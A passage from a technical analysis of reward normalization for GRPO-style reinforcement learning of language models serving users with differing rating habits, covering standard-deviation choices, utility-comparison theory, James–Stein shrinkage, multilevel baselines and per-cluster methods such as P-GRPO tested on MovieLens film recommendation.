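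One of their tests comes close to isolating the effect of the deviation. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems with Python tools, and the trainer subtracted each group's mean before dividing by the batch's deviation. The model averaged 24.1% on five sets of competition problems, compared with 22.6% for GRPO. The two methods also used different penalties for drifting from the starting model, which may account for some of the gain.

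In their other tests, they took the mean from the batch as well. REINFORCE++ and GRPO scored about the same on a benchmark of general chat (46.7 and 46.8). When the training set had only 30 problems, GRPO solved 95% of them but almost none of a new set, even with 16 attempts at each. REINFORCE++ solved 71% of the training problems and, with 16 attempts at each, 40% of the new ones.

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation has the same drawback as not dividing at all, because it preserves the differences between users' rating scales. If B's ratings are spread twice as widely as A's only because B uses more of the scale, B still moves the policy twice as far.

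### How much the choice has mattered in practice

Most comparisons of batch and group normalization on reasoning tasks find modest differences. Hu and colleagues cite three outside studies that favour the batch's deviation over the group's: *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, ScaleRL and DLER. ScaleRL used 16,000 GPU hours and found the batch version "slightly superior". DLER cut answers off at a length limit, and accuracy declined with group normalization but stayed stable with batch normalization. *Magistral* reported no significant difference.

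*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains models to express as much confidence as they have. In an ablation on an 8-billion-parameter model, removing the division by the standard deviation raised scores by an average of 0.06 across tasks.

Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps, running each variant twice. The average accuracies of four variants ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. The two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for a run of standard GRPO. Hou concludes that the choice of normalization doesn't matter much at this scale and length of training.

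These results may understate the effect on users with different tastes. A model can get better at easy and hard problems at the same time, so the weights mainly affect the order in which it learns them. Bereket and Leskovec found a much larger effect on a task where the answer rewarded for the same prompt varies with the outcome. Users who disagree create the same kind of conflict.

### What a narrow spread can mean

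The right weights depend on why a user's rewards vary so little. User A may use only a small part of the rating scale, in which case dividing by 0.1 removes a habit unrelated to A's preferences. A may care little which answer comes back, in which case the division exaggerates a mild preference. Or A may ask questions so easy that almost any answer is good, in which case the spread reflects the questions and will change if A asks harder ones.

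The trainer cannot separate these explanations from the rewards alone. Suppose A's rating is a + b·v, where v is how much A really values the answer and b is how far A stretches the scale. The standard deviation of A's ratings is then b times the standard deviation of v, and the trainer can estimate only that product. Ratings have the same spread when b is 0.5 and v has a standard deviation of 0.2 as when b is 1 and v has a standard deviation of 0.1. More ratings make the estimate of the product more precise but don't separate its factors. If A and B score the same answers, the trainer can rule out a difference in the questions but still can't tell a wide scale from strong feelings.

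Careless ratings also widen the spread. Hou randomly reversed 10% of a checker's verdicts during training, and two runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement obtained with a perfect checker. Hou's explanation is that the errors shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers to 0.8, and that GRPO's division cancels this reduction exactly. But each verdict is still 0 or 1, so the standard deviation doesn't shrink with the difference. At a true success rate of 20%, the errors raise the deviation from 0.40 to 0.44, so the division weakens the update further, to 73% of its size with a perfect checker. Adam can make up for the weaker update if the errors affect all prompts equally. If only some users rate carelessly, those users lose influence, which may be reasonable, since their ratings carry less information about what they want.

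### Giving every user an equal say

Economists face the same problem when they compare utilities, the numbers that represent a person's preferences. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten doesn't change the preferences they represent, so the numbers alone can't show whether Alice prefers coffee to tea more strongly than Bob prefers beer to vodka. In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) propose rescaling each person's utilities to the same variance. Most of their article is about conflicting moral theories, but they expect the arguments to be relevant to people too.

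Cotton-Barratt and colleagues aim to give each person an "equal say". An older rule sets everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. Under that rule, a person who finds a few outcomes extremely good or bad has little influence over ordinary decisions, while a person who sorts all outcomes into good and bad has a lot. They offer two formal arguments for equal variance instead.

One argument for dividing by the standard deviation is geometric. If there are n possible outcomes, a person's utilities form a point in n-dimensional space. People who are indifferent between all outcomes lie on a single line and have no influence on a decision. A person's distance from that line is proportional to the standard deviation of their utilities, so putting everybody at the same distance gives everybody the same variance. This holds for straight-line distance, but other measures of distance lead to equalizing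 the range or the average distance from the median.

The other argument comes from voting theory. A tiny increase in anyone's weight should improve the expected decision by the same amount, measured on that person's normalized scale. Only equal variance meets this condition. If all that counts is how often a person changes the decision, the right measure of spread is the average difference between two outcomes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore call their conclusion tentative. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator says the work failed in a certain sense, because the group found no clearly best method.

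Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish narrow normalization, which rescales utilities within each decision, from broad normalization, which rescales them once across all decisions. They prefer broad normalization because narrow methods can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, and don't allow one decision to matter more to someone than another. GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation is narrow, since it gives rewards the same spread on a user's most trivial question as on their most important one, so their proposal doesn't support it. Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards over a user's whole history is closer to broad normalization, and a trainer can still subtract each group's own mean. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want the scale to stay fixed, whereas a user's standard deviation changes with the policy's answers.

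The main objection to dividing by each user's own standard deviation is that some people really do have more at stake. Suppose a policy can't tell user A from user B and must choose between two answers. A scores them 0.9 and 0.7, B scores them 0.1 and 0.5, and A sends 60% of the prompts. On raw rewards the second answer wins, because B's loss from the first (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) outweighs A's gain (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). If the policy currently picks each answer half the time, dividing by each user's deviation turns both differences into 2, and the first answer wins by 1.2 (0.6 × 2) to 0.8 (0.4 × 2). With only two answers, this always produces a majority vote, however strongly the minority objects. That is fair if B merely uses a wider scale, but not if the first answer hurts B twice as much as it helps A.

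Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss this objection for moral theories, where critics can reply that fairness is owed to people, not theories. Users are people, so that reply doesn't apply to them. Equal variance can then be a deliberate choice to limit the influence of users with extreme preferences, even if those preferences are real.

Using separate deviations also limits how much users gain by exaggerating. Under a pooled deviation, a user who doubles the range of their ratings gains up to twice the influence, while under separate deviations the doubling cancels out. According to *Comparing Utilities*, equal variance removes any incentive to misreport preferences if everybody agrees on how likely the outcomes are. Users of a language model are unlikely to agree on that. A user who expects the policy to give one of two particular answers can still exaggerate the difference between them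 by rating all the others alike.

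## Theory: shrinkage and multilevel models

A trainer has to estimate a user's true mean and standard deviation from a limited number of rewards. Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied how to combine an individual's data with the population's. For means, their theory gives the number of rewards at which separate statistics become more accurate than pooled ones, and it shows that a weighted mix has a lower average error than either. It also identifies the users for whom the mix is worse.

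### The error in a user's mean

Let M be the population mean and δ the distance between M and one user's true mean. If the user has given n independent rewards, each with variance σ², their average estimates the user's true mean with an expected squared error of V = σ²/n. Using M as the estimate instead gives a squared error of δ², whose average over all users is the between-user variance τ².

Partial pooling puts weight ω on the user's own average and 1 − ω on M. Noise in the user's average then contributes ω²V to the squared error, and the pull towards M contributes (1 − ω)²δ². Over all users this comes to

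average squared error = ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ²

The error is smallest where its derivative with respect to ω is zero, which happens when ωV = (1 − ω)τ². Solving for ω gives the shrinkage weight, and substituting it back gives the error:

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)  and  smallest error = τ²V / (τ² + V)

This error is always below both V and τ², because its reciprocal is 1/V + 1/τ². Statisticians call the reciprocal of a variance its precision, so the precision of the mix is the sum of the precisions of its two parts.

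Separate and pooled means do equally well when V = τ², which happens at n = σ²/τ² rewards. With σ = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, that is 0.09/0.01 = 9 rewards.

| Rewards from the user | ω | Error if separate | Error if pooled | Error if partly pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| 27 | 0.75 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
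| 81 | 0.90 | 0.0011 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |

In this example, the weight on the user's mean is n/(n + 9), so the population's mean counts for as much as nine rewards from the user. If a user's three rewards average 0.30 and the population averages 0.55, the estimate is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.4875. Mixing helps most near the break-even point, where either mean alone would give the same error and mixing halves it. Far from that point, the better of the two means is almost as accurate as the mixture.

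The break-even depends heavily on how much users differ. Users A and B had standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, and each user's true mean was 0.25 away from the pooled mean of 0.55. Their break-evens are 0.16 and 0.64 rewards, so a single reward from either user is, on average, a better baseline than the pooled mean.

Error in the baseline adds to the variance of the reward itself, which is 0.09 in the table's example. With three rewards per user, the total variance is 0.12 with separate means, 0.10 with a pooled mean and 0.0975 with partial pooling. With 27 rewards per user, the totals are 0.0933, 0.10 and 0.0925. Partial pooling is never the worst choice, but when answers vary much more than users do, it improves on the better of the other two by only a few percent of the noise in training.

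The same formula appears in multilevel models, which describe data arranged in levels, such as rewards within users within a population. Gelman and Pardoe (2006) give it for the basic model, although their ω is the weight on the population. Gelman and Hill, in *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models*, treat the two extremes as special cases of a multilevel model. Setting the between-user variance to zero gives full pooling, and setting it to infinity gives full separation.

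### Why shrinkage works without knowing the population

The derivation takes M and τ² as known. In *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, Stein (1956) showed that shrinkage can help even when neither is known. Observed means are more spread out than true means because noise adds to the real differences. At three rewards per user, the observed means in the example have a variance of τ² + V = 0.04, four times the true variance of 0.01. Many of the highest and lowest means are extreme partly by luck, so pulling all the means inwards reduces the total error.

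Stein proved that for three or more means with normally distributed noise, some estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the observed means, whatever the true means are. For one or two means no such estimator exists. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, published an explicit formula. In the version that shrinks N observed means towards their own average, the weight on each user's mean is

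ω = 1 − (N − 3)V / S

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the observed means and their average. This version needs at least four means, all with the same V. A textbook chapter, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, explains the connection with the earlier formula. On average, (N − 3)/S equals 1/(τ² + V), so the data supply the variance that a Bayesian would have to know beforehand. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes.

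James and Stein also state, without proof, that the improvement doesn't depend on normal noise, though for other distributions they claim it only for weaker shrinkage. In either case, the improvement is in the total error over all users. The theorem also doesn't help with A and B alone, because two users are too few, so a trainer with only those two would need outside information to choose ω.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the method by using 18 baseball players' batting averages after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The estimated ω was 0.209, which puts the break-even at about 170 attempts. On a scale that gives every player the same sampling error, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 after shrinkage. The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players.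 Roberto Clemente, the best hitter in the sample, was one of the three exceptions. He had hit .400, his shrunken estimate was .290, and he went on to hit .346.

### Estimating how much users differ

The usual way to estimate τ² is to subtract the noise from the observed spread:

estimated τ² = variance of the users' observed means − average V

In the example with three rewards per user, this means subtracting 0.03 from an observed variance that should be about 0.04. With only 20 users, the observed variance has a standard error of 0.013, more than the 0.01 the trainer wants to measure. The estimate is negative about 23% of the time with 20 users and 44% of the time with five, even if the trainer knows σ² exactly. With 1,000 users, the standard error drops to 0.002.

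Statisticians usually replace a negative estimate with zero, as Raj does for raters. Shrinkage then becomes full pooling, and real differences between users disappear from the baseline. Efron and Morris recommend the same cutoff for the James–Stein weight. Without it, ω could be negative, and a user with below-average rewards would receive an above-average estimate.

When they shrink across prompts, Han et al. and Zeng et al. use the raw variance of the observed means as τ², without the subtraction. If a trainer did this with users, the weight in the example would be 0.04/0.07 = 0.57 instead of 0.25, and the average error would be 0.0116. That is much better than the 0.03 from separate means but slightly worse than the 0.01 from pooling. Apart from sampling error, this shortcut always gives a user's own mean a weight of at least one half, which is cautious when users differ but adds avoidable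 noise when they are identical.

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows how much estimating τ² increases the error when the center is known. With ten means and τ² equal to V, the error is 20% higher than with the true τ². If the trainer also estimates M, the error is 1 + 3V/(Nτ²) times what it would be with the true M and τ². In the example with three rewards per user, that factor is 1.9 for ten users, which raises the error from 0.0075 to 0.0143. Pooling would give 0.012, allowing for the noise in the estimated M. The plain James–Stein rule has a lower error than pooling only with more than 19 users, though the cutoff at zero lowers that number somewhat.

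A rough estimate of τ² is usually good enough when there are many users. Using the wrong ω adds (ω − best ω)² × (τ² + V) to the average error, so small mistakes in ω add very little. At three rewards per user, using an estimate of τ² that is twice the true value raises the error by 12%, and using one that is half the true value raises it by 6%.

### Which users lose

These averages hide large differences between users. For one user at distance δ from the population's mean, the expected error under partial pooling is ω²V + (1 − ω)²δ². This is larger than V, the error of the user's own mean, when

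δ² > V(1 + ω)/(1 − ω) = 2τ² + V

Shrinkage hurts any user whose true mean lies further than √(2τ² + V) from the population's mean. In the example, this distance is 0.224 with three rewards per user and 0.153 with 27. If users' means follow a normal distribution, shrinkage hurts about 2.5% of users with three rewards and 13% with 27. More data increases this share because the average of a user's own rewards becomes a more accurate estimate, but it also reduces the harm to those users.

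Assuming a normal distribution makes shrinkage look safer than it is if the unusual users form a cluster. Suppose that 90% of users have a true mean of 0.8 and 10% have a true mean of 0.3, and that each user has four rewards with a standard deviation of 0.2. The population mean is then 0.75, τ² is 0.0225, V is 0.01 and ω is 0.69.

| Users | Distance from M | Error if separate | Error if pooled | Error if partly pooled |
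|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| Minority | 0.45 | 0.0100 | 0.2025 | 0.0240 |
| Average | – | 0.0100 | 0.0225 | 0.0069 |

Partial pooling reduces the average error by 31% compared with separate means. It halves the majority's error but multiplies the minority's by 2.4, though the minority's error is still far lower than with a pooled mean. With two clusters and plenty of data, shrinkage increases the smaller cluster's error whenever that cluster contains less than a third of the users.

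Stein noticed this problem in his original article. If a single true mean differs from all the rest, its squared error can be as large as that of all the others combined. In a less extreme simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, nine of the ten true means lie between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and lowered the error for each of the nine, but it raised the error for the tenth from 1.08 to 2.04.

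One remedy is to limit how far an estimate can move. In an earlier article, Efron and Morris pointed out that the usual Bayes estimate has a high expected error when an individual's true mean is far from the population mean, and proposed compromises between that estimate and the individual's observed mean. Their limited-translation rule shrinks the estimate as usual, but never moves it more than a set number of standard errors from the observed mean.

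In the baseball data, Efron and Morris set the limit at 0.68 standard errors. Under full shrinkage, a single player's expected squared error could be as much as 4.60 times that of the raw average. The limit reduced this to 1.52 times and kept 80% of the improvement expected from full shrinkage. It changed Clemente's prediction from .290 to .351, close to the .346 he achieved. But it made Thurman Munson's prediction worse, lowering it from .244 to .218. Munson had started the season at .178 and hit .316 for the rest of it. Forty-five attempts are too few to tell an unusual player from an unlucky one, so a limit that protects unusual players also keeps the predictions for unlucky ones too close to their poor early averages.

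For the user whose three rewards averaged 0.30, the standard error is 0.173. If the estimate could move at most 0.68 standard errors from that average, it would be 0.418 instead of 0.4875.

### Exchangeable users and better targets

Efron and Morris had included Clemente on purpose, knowing from other seasons that he was exceptional. The players were therefore not exchangeable, since prior knowledge set one of them apart. The single population mean M is the right target for shrinkage only if users are exchangeable. If the trainer knows something about a user that predicts their rewards, the estimate should move towards that prediction instead.

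*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* illustrates this with the kidney function of 157 volunteers, which declines with age. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, while a straight line fitted to all the volunteers gives −1.46 at that age. Most statisticians would use the line to estimate the score of a new 55-year-old. For the 55-year-old already measured, shrinking the volunteer's score towards the line gives −0.45, with a weight of 0.70 on the volunteer's own score.

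The formula stays the same, but τ² now measures how much users differ from their predictions. Suppose predictions from user profiles account for half of the between-user variance in the original example, so τ² falls from 0.01 to 0.005. With three rewards per user, the average error falls from 0.0075 to 0.0043. The break-even rises from 9 rewards to 18. Good predictions therefore justify more pooling, because they leave less of the difference between users to estimate from each user's own rewards.

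A cluster's mean can serve as the prediction. In the example with a minority of one tenth, shrinking each user towards their own cluster's mean would remove the minority's loss entirely if the trainer knows the clusters. But if the trainer assumed that users within a cluster don't differ, a user placed in the wrong cluster would be worse off than before. Stein likewise advised splitting a large set of means into parts and shrinking within each part, but wanted each part to be large. Small clusters have noisy means, which a multilevel model can shrink towards the population's mean.

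Users also differ in how many rewards they give, so each needs a separate ω. Efron and Morris show how much this matters using infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador, measured relative to the expected rate. The city with the highest observed rate, 0.293, also had the largest standard error, 0.304, and shrinkage reduced its estimate to 0.035. The city with the second-highest rate, 0.214, had a standard error of only 0.039, so its estimate fell only to 0.192, the highest of the 36. Similarly, a trainer should not treat a user as the worst served because of two very low rewards.

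If M is a plain average of all rewards, it mostly reflects the heaviest users. A multilevel model instead weights each user's mean by 1/(τ² + V). In the original example, this gives a user with 1,000 rewards 8% more weight than a user with 100, and about four times as much as a user with three.

Even with unequal sample sizes, shrinkage can benefit each individual in expectation if individuals' true values are random draws from the population. Morris (2012) analyzes hospital data with an estimator that, under this assumption, has an expected error no higher than that of the raw figure for any single hospital. A user about whom the trainer knows nothing can expect to gain in the same way, but a user from a known minority can't, because the trainer already knows that this user is not a random draw.

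### Shrinking standard deviations

Standard deviations are harder to estimate than means. For normally distributed rewards, the standard error of an estimated variance is √(2/(n − 1)) times the true variance. The standard error is therefore 100% of the true variance with three rewards, 50% with nine and 28% with 27.

Dividing by such an estimate also inflates advantages on average, because an underestimate raises the advantage more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. Suppose the trainer divides new rewards by the standard deviation of a user's past rewards. On average, the user's weight is then 1.77 times what the true standard deviation would give with three past rewards, 1.11 times with nine and 1.03 times with 27. With two past rewards, the average is infinite. Using separate standard deviations therefore favors new users over established ones with the same true spread, and does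 so erratically.

Geneticists face the same difficulty when they measure thousands of genes in a handful of samples. Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression in Microarray*, shrinks each gene's variance towards a common value:

moderated variance = (d₀s₀² + d·s²) / (d₀ + d)

Here s² is the gene's own variance and d is its degrees of freedom, which would be n − 1 for a user with n rewards. The common value is s₀², and it counts for d₀ degrees of freedom, so the weight on the gene's own variance is d/(d₀ + d). Smyth estimates d₀ from the spread of the logarithms of the observed variances, after subtracting the spread expected from chance alone. If nothing is left, the method pools completely. In a zebrafish experiment with d = 3, the estimated d₀ was 4.17, which put a weight of 0.42 on each gene's own variance.

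Suppose a user's four past rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02, the common deviation is 0.15 and d₀ is 4. The moderated deviation is then 0.114. A reward 0.1 above the user's mean would have an advantage of 5 if divided by the user's own deviation, but only 0.88 if divided by the moderated one.

Smyth compared the three approaches in simulations with 15,000 genes, 300 of which truly differed between two conditions. Each method ranked the genes by the estimated difference, either undivided or divided by a standard deviation, much as GRPO divides a reward after subtracting the mean. Ranking by the undivided difference gives the same order as dividing every difference by one pooled standard deviation. The table shows the probability that each method ranks a gene that truly differs above one that doesn't.

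| True variances of the genes | Pooled | Separate | Partly pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | 0.688 | 0.748 | 0.753 |
| Somewhat different | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.759 |
| Nearly equal | 0.771 | 0.750 | 0.771 |

Partial pooling matched or beat the better of the other two methods each time, though by no more than 0.011. The simulated genes followed the model that partial pooling assumes, which favors it.

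In real data, a few genes may vary too much to fit the model. Phipson, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Hyperparameter Estimation Protects Against Hypervariable Genes and Improves Power to Detect*, found that such genes can make d₀ too low, which weakens shrinkage for all the others. They pull in the most extreme variances before estimating d₀, then shrink the outliers less than the rest. In simulations with 250 such genes among 10,000, this produced fewer false discoveries and found more of the real differences. A few erratic raters could similarly weaken the shrinkage of a trainer's estimates for everyone else.

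Variances can also be shrunk towards a better target than a common value. In *How does limma-trend work?*, Nandy, Ling and Ignatiadis (2026) study a method that shrinks each gene's variance towards a curve fitted to another property, such as the gene's average activity. They warn against treating the curve as exact, because some differences in variance remain that no curve explains. In their simulations, a method that ignored those differences produced too many false discoveries. For users, the property could be the average reward, since ratings that are all near the top of the scale have little room to vary. For thumbs-up ratings, the curve is exact because the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the user's approval rate, so shrinking p is enough. If a user has liked none of four answers and shrinkage moves p from 0 to 0.2, the standard deviation becomes 0.4 instead of 0.

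However, the best estimate of a user's standard deviation isn't necessarily the best divisor, because the divisor also affects how much each user counts, and no error formula can determine how much each user should count. Under partial pooling, a user with little data gets about the same weight as under a shared standard deviation. As the user's data grows, that weight moves towards the equal weight that users get when each has a separate standard deviation.

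### Combining a group, a user and a population

So far, each user has had only one mean, but prompts differ too. A multilevel model with both effects writes each reward as

reward = M + user effect + prompt effect + answer noise

The three random parts have variances τ², κ² and σ². The prompt effect measures how much harder or easier this prompt is than the user's usual ones. The trainer wants the baseline to be the expected reward for this user on this prompt, which is the sum of the first three terms.

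Three sources can help estimate a user's expected reward on a prompt. The group's mean comes from the same user and prompt, but from few answers. The user's history covers the same user on other prompts, and the population's mean covers other users and other prompts. Let m be the mean reward of the G − 1 answers in the group other than the one the trainer is scoring. Its error is V = σ²/(G − 1). Let H be the mean of K earlier groups from the same user, each on a different prompt. As an estimate of the user's usual reward level, H has error W = (κ² + σ²/G)/K.

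The trainer can combine them in two steps, weighting each source by its precision. The first step estimates the user's usual level L from the history and the population:

L = (H/W + M/τ²) / (1/W + 1/τ²), with error P = τ²W / (τ² + W)

The second step combines L with the group's mean. As an estimate for this particular prompt, L has the error κ² + P, because the prompt may be unusual for the user:

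baseline = (m/V + L/(κ² + P)) / (1/V + 1/(κ² + P))

The table applies this to groups of four answers and a history of ten groups, with σ = 0.3. In the first column of figures, prompts differ twice as much as users do (κ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1). The second column swaps these two values.

| | Prompts differ more | Users differ more |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the group's mean | 59% | 30% |
| Weight on the user's history | 25% | 65% |
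| Weight on the population's mean | 16% | 5% |
| Error of the group's mean alone | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Error of the user's history alone | 0.046 | 0.013 |
| Error of the group and the population combined | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Error of all three combined | 0.018 | 0.009 |

Zeng and colleagues and Han and colleagues mix the group's mean with the population's, without a user level. When prompts differ more than users, adding the user's history to this mix reduces the error by only 5%, and replacing the group's mean with the history makes the baseline worse. When users differ more than prompts, adding the history to the mix halves the error, and the history alone beats the group's mean. A designer should therefore measure κ² and τ² before building separate statistics for each user. The history and the population's mean both help less when groups are larger, because the group's own mean is more precise.

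The formula for W also shows why a user's rewards carry less information than the same number of independent rewards. The ten groups contain 40 rewards, but the four in each group share a prompt. When prompts differ more than users, the true value of W is 0.00625. Treating the 40 rewards as independent would give 0.00325, and the trainer would give the user's history too much weight.

The history also lags behind an improving policy. If the user's expected reward has risen by 0.2, the lag increases the squared error of H by up to 0.04. When prompts differ more than users, including the full 0.04 in W reduces the history's share of the baseline from 25% to 7%.

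The trainer doesn't have to estimate every variance separately. Stein observed that we can shrink an estimate towards the result of an earlier experiment. The error is then nearly as low as if we had weighted the two experiments by precision, even when the noise in the earlier one is unknown. The trainer can likewise shrink towards L and measure the average squared distance of group means from it. Subtracting V from that average gives an estimate of κ² + P that also includes the effect of an outdated history.

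## Training runs that normalize each cluster or user separately

Three methods from 2026 normalize rewards using a mean or a standard deviation computed from one user or several similar users, and each beat ordinary GRPO in its developers' experiments. Wang and colleagues at Apple developed Personalized GRPO (P-GRPO). Zhang and colleagues developed PARPO for agents, which are models that complete tasks by using software tools. Wang, Yin and colleagues at Amazon developed preference-batched GRPO (*PB-GRPO*, 2026) for long conversations.

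| Method | Subtracts | Divides by |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The group's mean | The group's deviation |
| P-GRPO | The cluster's historical mean | The cluster's historical deviation |
| PARPO, for preference rewards | The group's mean, or a limit from the user's history if that is higher | The user's running deviation |
| PB-GRPO | The group's mean | One deviation for all users with the same preference |

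Only P-GRPO always drops the group's own mean. None of the methods uses a shrinkage weight, so their results are evidence about using separate statistics but not direct evidence about partial pooling.

### How P-GRPO keeps its records

P-GRPO updates each cluster's reward count n, mean m and sum S of squared distances from the mean with a procedure that B. P. Welford published in 1962. When a reward r arrives, the trainer computes

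n ← n + 1
d = r − m
m ← m + d/n
S ← S + d · (r − m)

The last line uses the new mean, and the variance is S/n. Suppose a cluster's first three rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so m is 0.3 and S is 0.02. A fourth reward of 0.7 gives d = 0.4, raises m to 0.4 and adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to S. The variance is then 0.14/4 = 0.035, which the trainer can compute without storing the old rewards.

A standard deviation computed from a few rewards can be tiny, and dividing by it then produces very large advantages. P-GRPO therefore starts with a warm-up that uses statistics from the current batch until the cluster has a minimum number of rewards. Shrinkage would make the switch to the cluster's own statistics gradual.

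A P-GRPO advantage equals GRPO's advantage multiplied by the ratio of the group's standard deviation to the cluster's, plus an offset that compares the group's mean with the cluster's. The ratio usually shrinks GRPO's advantages, although Wang and colleagues argue that it amplifies updates for clusters with small standard deviations, which would counteract the suppression of minorities. A cluster's variance is the average variance within its groups plus the variance of the groups' means, so unless the policy is changing fast, the cluster's standard deviation can't be smaller than its groups' typical standard deviation. For example, if rewards within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the groups' means do too, the cluster's standard deviation is 0.42 and the ratio is 0.71.

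Wang and colleagues describe the offset as a progress signal, since it is positive when a group does better than the cluster's past average. However, the offset cancels in the expected update when answers are sampled from the current model. The answers in these runs were close to that case, because the ratio of new to old token probabilities stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 and clipping almost never applied. The offset should therefore have mostly added noise.

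### A pass-rate example that fits both methods

Wang and colleagues support their case against GRPO with an example in which rewards are right or wrong and some preferences are harder to satisfy than others. Let ρ (rho) be the pass rate, the probability that an answer satisfies the user. In a large group, a right answer then has the advantage √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and a wrong one −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)). Their average size, ignoring the sign, is

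ρ · √((1 − ρ)/ρ) + (1 − ρ) · √(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = 2√(ρ(1 − ρ))

With binary rewards and a pass rate of ρ, the mean absolute advantage under GRPO is 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)). This is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.6 at 10%, so GRPO seems to learn less from preferences that are hard to satisfy. But if every prompt in a cluster has the same pass rate, the cluster's historical mean is also ρ and its standard deviation is √(ρ(1 − ρ)). P-GRPO then gives the same advantages as GRPO, so this example doesn't distinguish the two methods.

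P-GRPO and GRPO differ when pass rates vary within a cluster. Suppose half of a cluster's prompts have a 10% pass rate and the other half have a 90% pass rate. The cluster's historical mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so P-GRPO gives every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1. On the hard prompts, the average size of the advantages is 1 under P-GRPO and 0.6 under GRPO. But the weight on a small gain in the pass rate, which is 1 divided by the standard deviation, is 2 under P-GRPO and 3.3 under GRPO. P-GRPO's larger advantages produce a smaller expected update because much of their size comes from the offset between the prompt's mean reward and the cluster's.

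An earlier version of the paper used an example with the same weakness. In it, a reward is an answer's quality multiplied by the user's sensitivity, plus a fixed amount and random noise. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 and noise has one of 0.1, quality accounts for 80% of the variance in rewards for a user with a sensitivity of 1, but only 50% for a user with a sensitivity of 0.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that GRPO favors users with more discriminating feedback. Dividing by a historical standard deviation instead rescales quality and noise together, so noise still accounts for half the variance in the less sensitive user's rewards.

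### Results on film recommendation

The main experiment uses MovieLens-1M, a set of about a million film ratings from 6,040 users. The policy reads a user's profile and viewing history and must pick the film the user watched next from four candidates, three of them random. The reward for a correct answer is ten times the reward for correct formatting. Wang and colleagues used K-means, an algorithm that groups similar records, to divide the users into ten clusters by sex, age bracket and occupation.

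They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in several ways. One comparison method, which they call Stratified GRPO, normalizes rewards within each cluster in the current batch. Another, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), uses an additional network to infer hidden preferences. They also ran P-GRPO with everybody in a single cluster, and with ten randomly assigned clusters.

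| Method | Rewards behind the mean and deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The group | 71.90% |
| P-GRPO, random labels | Ten random samples of all past rewards | 72.03% |
| P-GRPO, one cluster | All past rewards | 72.99% |
| Stratified GRPO | The cluster's rewards in the batch | 73.66% |
| VPL | Not applicable | 75.31% |
| P-GRPO, ten clusters | The cluster's past rewards | 75.66% |

P-GRPO beat GRPO by 3.8 percentage points and matched VPL. The accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters fell from 12.5 points with GRPO to 11.3 with P-GRPO.

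In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced increasing shares of the cluster labels with random ones. Accuracy fell from 75.66% with correct labels to 75.16% with a quarter replaced, 74.28% with half, 73.93% with three quarters and 72.03% with all. This steady decline is the best evidence that the clusters matter, since five runs would fall in that order by chance only once in 120.

This test also approximates partial pooling. If a fraction η of the labels is random and the clusters are equally large, a user's average baseline gives the user's own cluster a weight of (1 − η)² and the population the rest. Replacing a quarter of the labels therefore corresponds to an ω of 0.56, and it lowered accuracy by only half a point. The comparison is imperfect because a user whose label is wrong gets another cluster's baseline, which adds noise that real partial pooling would avoid.

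Wang and colleagues also varied the number of clusters.

| Clusters | Accuracy | Disparity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.99% | 10.1 |
| 5 | 75.22% | 8.5 |
| 10 | 75.66% | 11.3 |
| 15 | 75.20% | 10.2 |
| 20 | 75.66% | 6.9 |
| 25 | 76.12% | 9.4 |
| 30 | 74.67% | 16.9 |
| 50 | 74.09% | 26.9 |

They attribute the high disparity at 30 and 50 clusters to too little data in each cluster. They also note that disparity was lowest at 20 clusters, the number that scored best on a separate measure of how cleanly the profiles divide.

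Too little data in the running statistics is a doubtful explanation. With ten clusters, the gap of 11.3 points between the best and worst suggests that the clusters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 0.037, or less if some of the gap is chance. A right-or-wrong reward at 75.66% accuracy has a variance of 0.184, so a cluster's own mean becomes a better estimate of its true accuracy than the population mean after about 0.184/0.037² ≈ 135 independent rewards. Even with 50 clusters, each has about 120 users, so a run of normal length should pass 135 rewards per cluster early.

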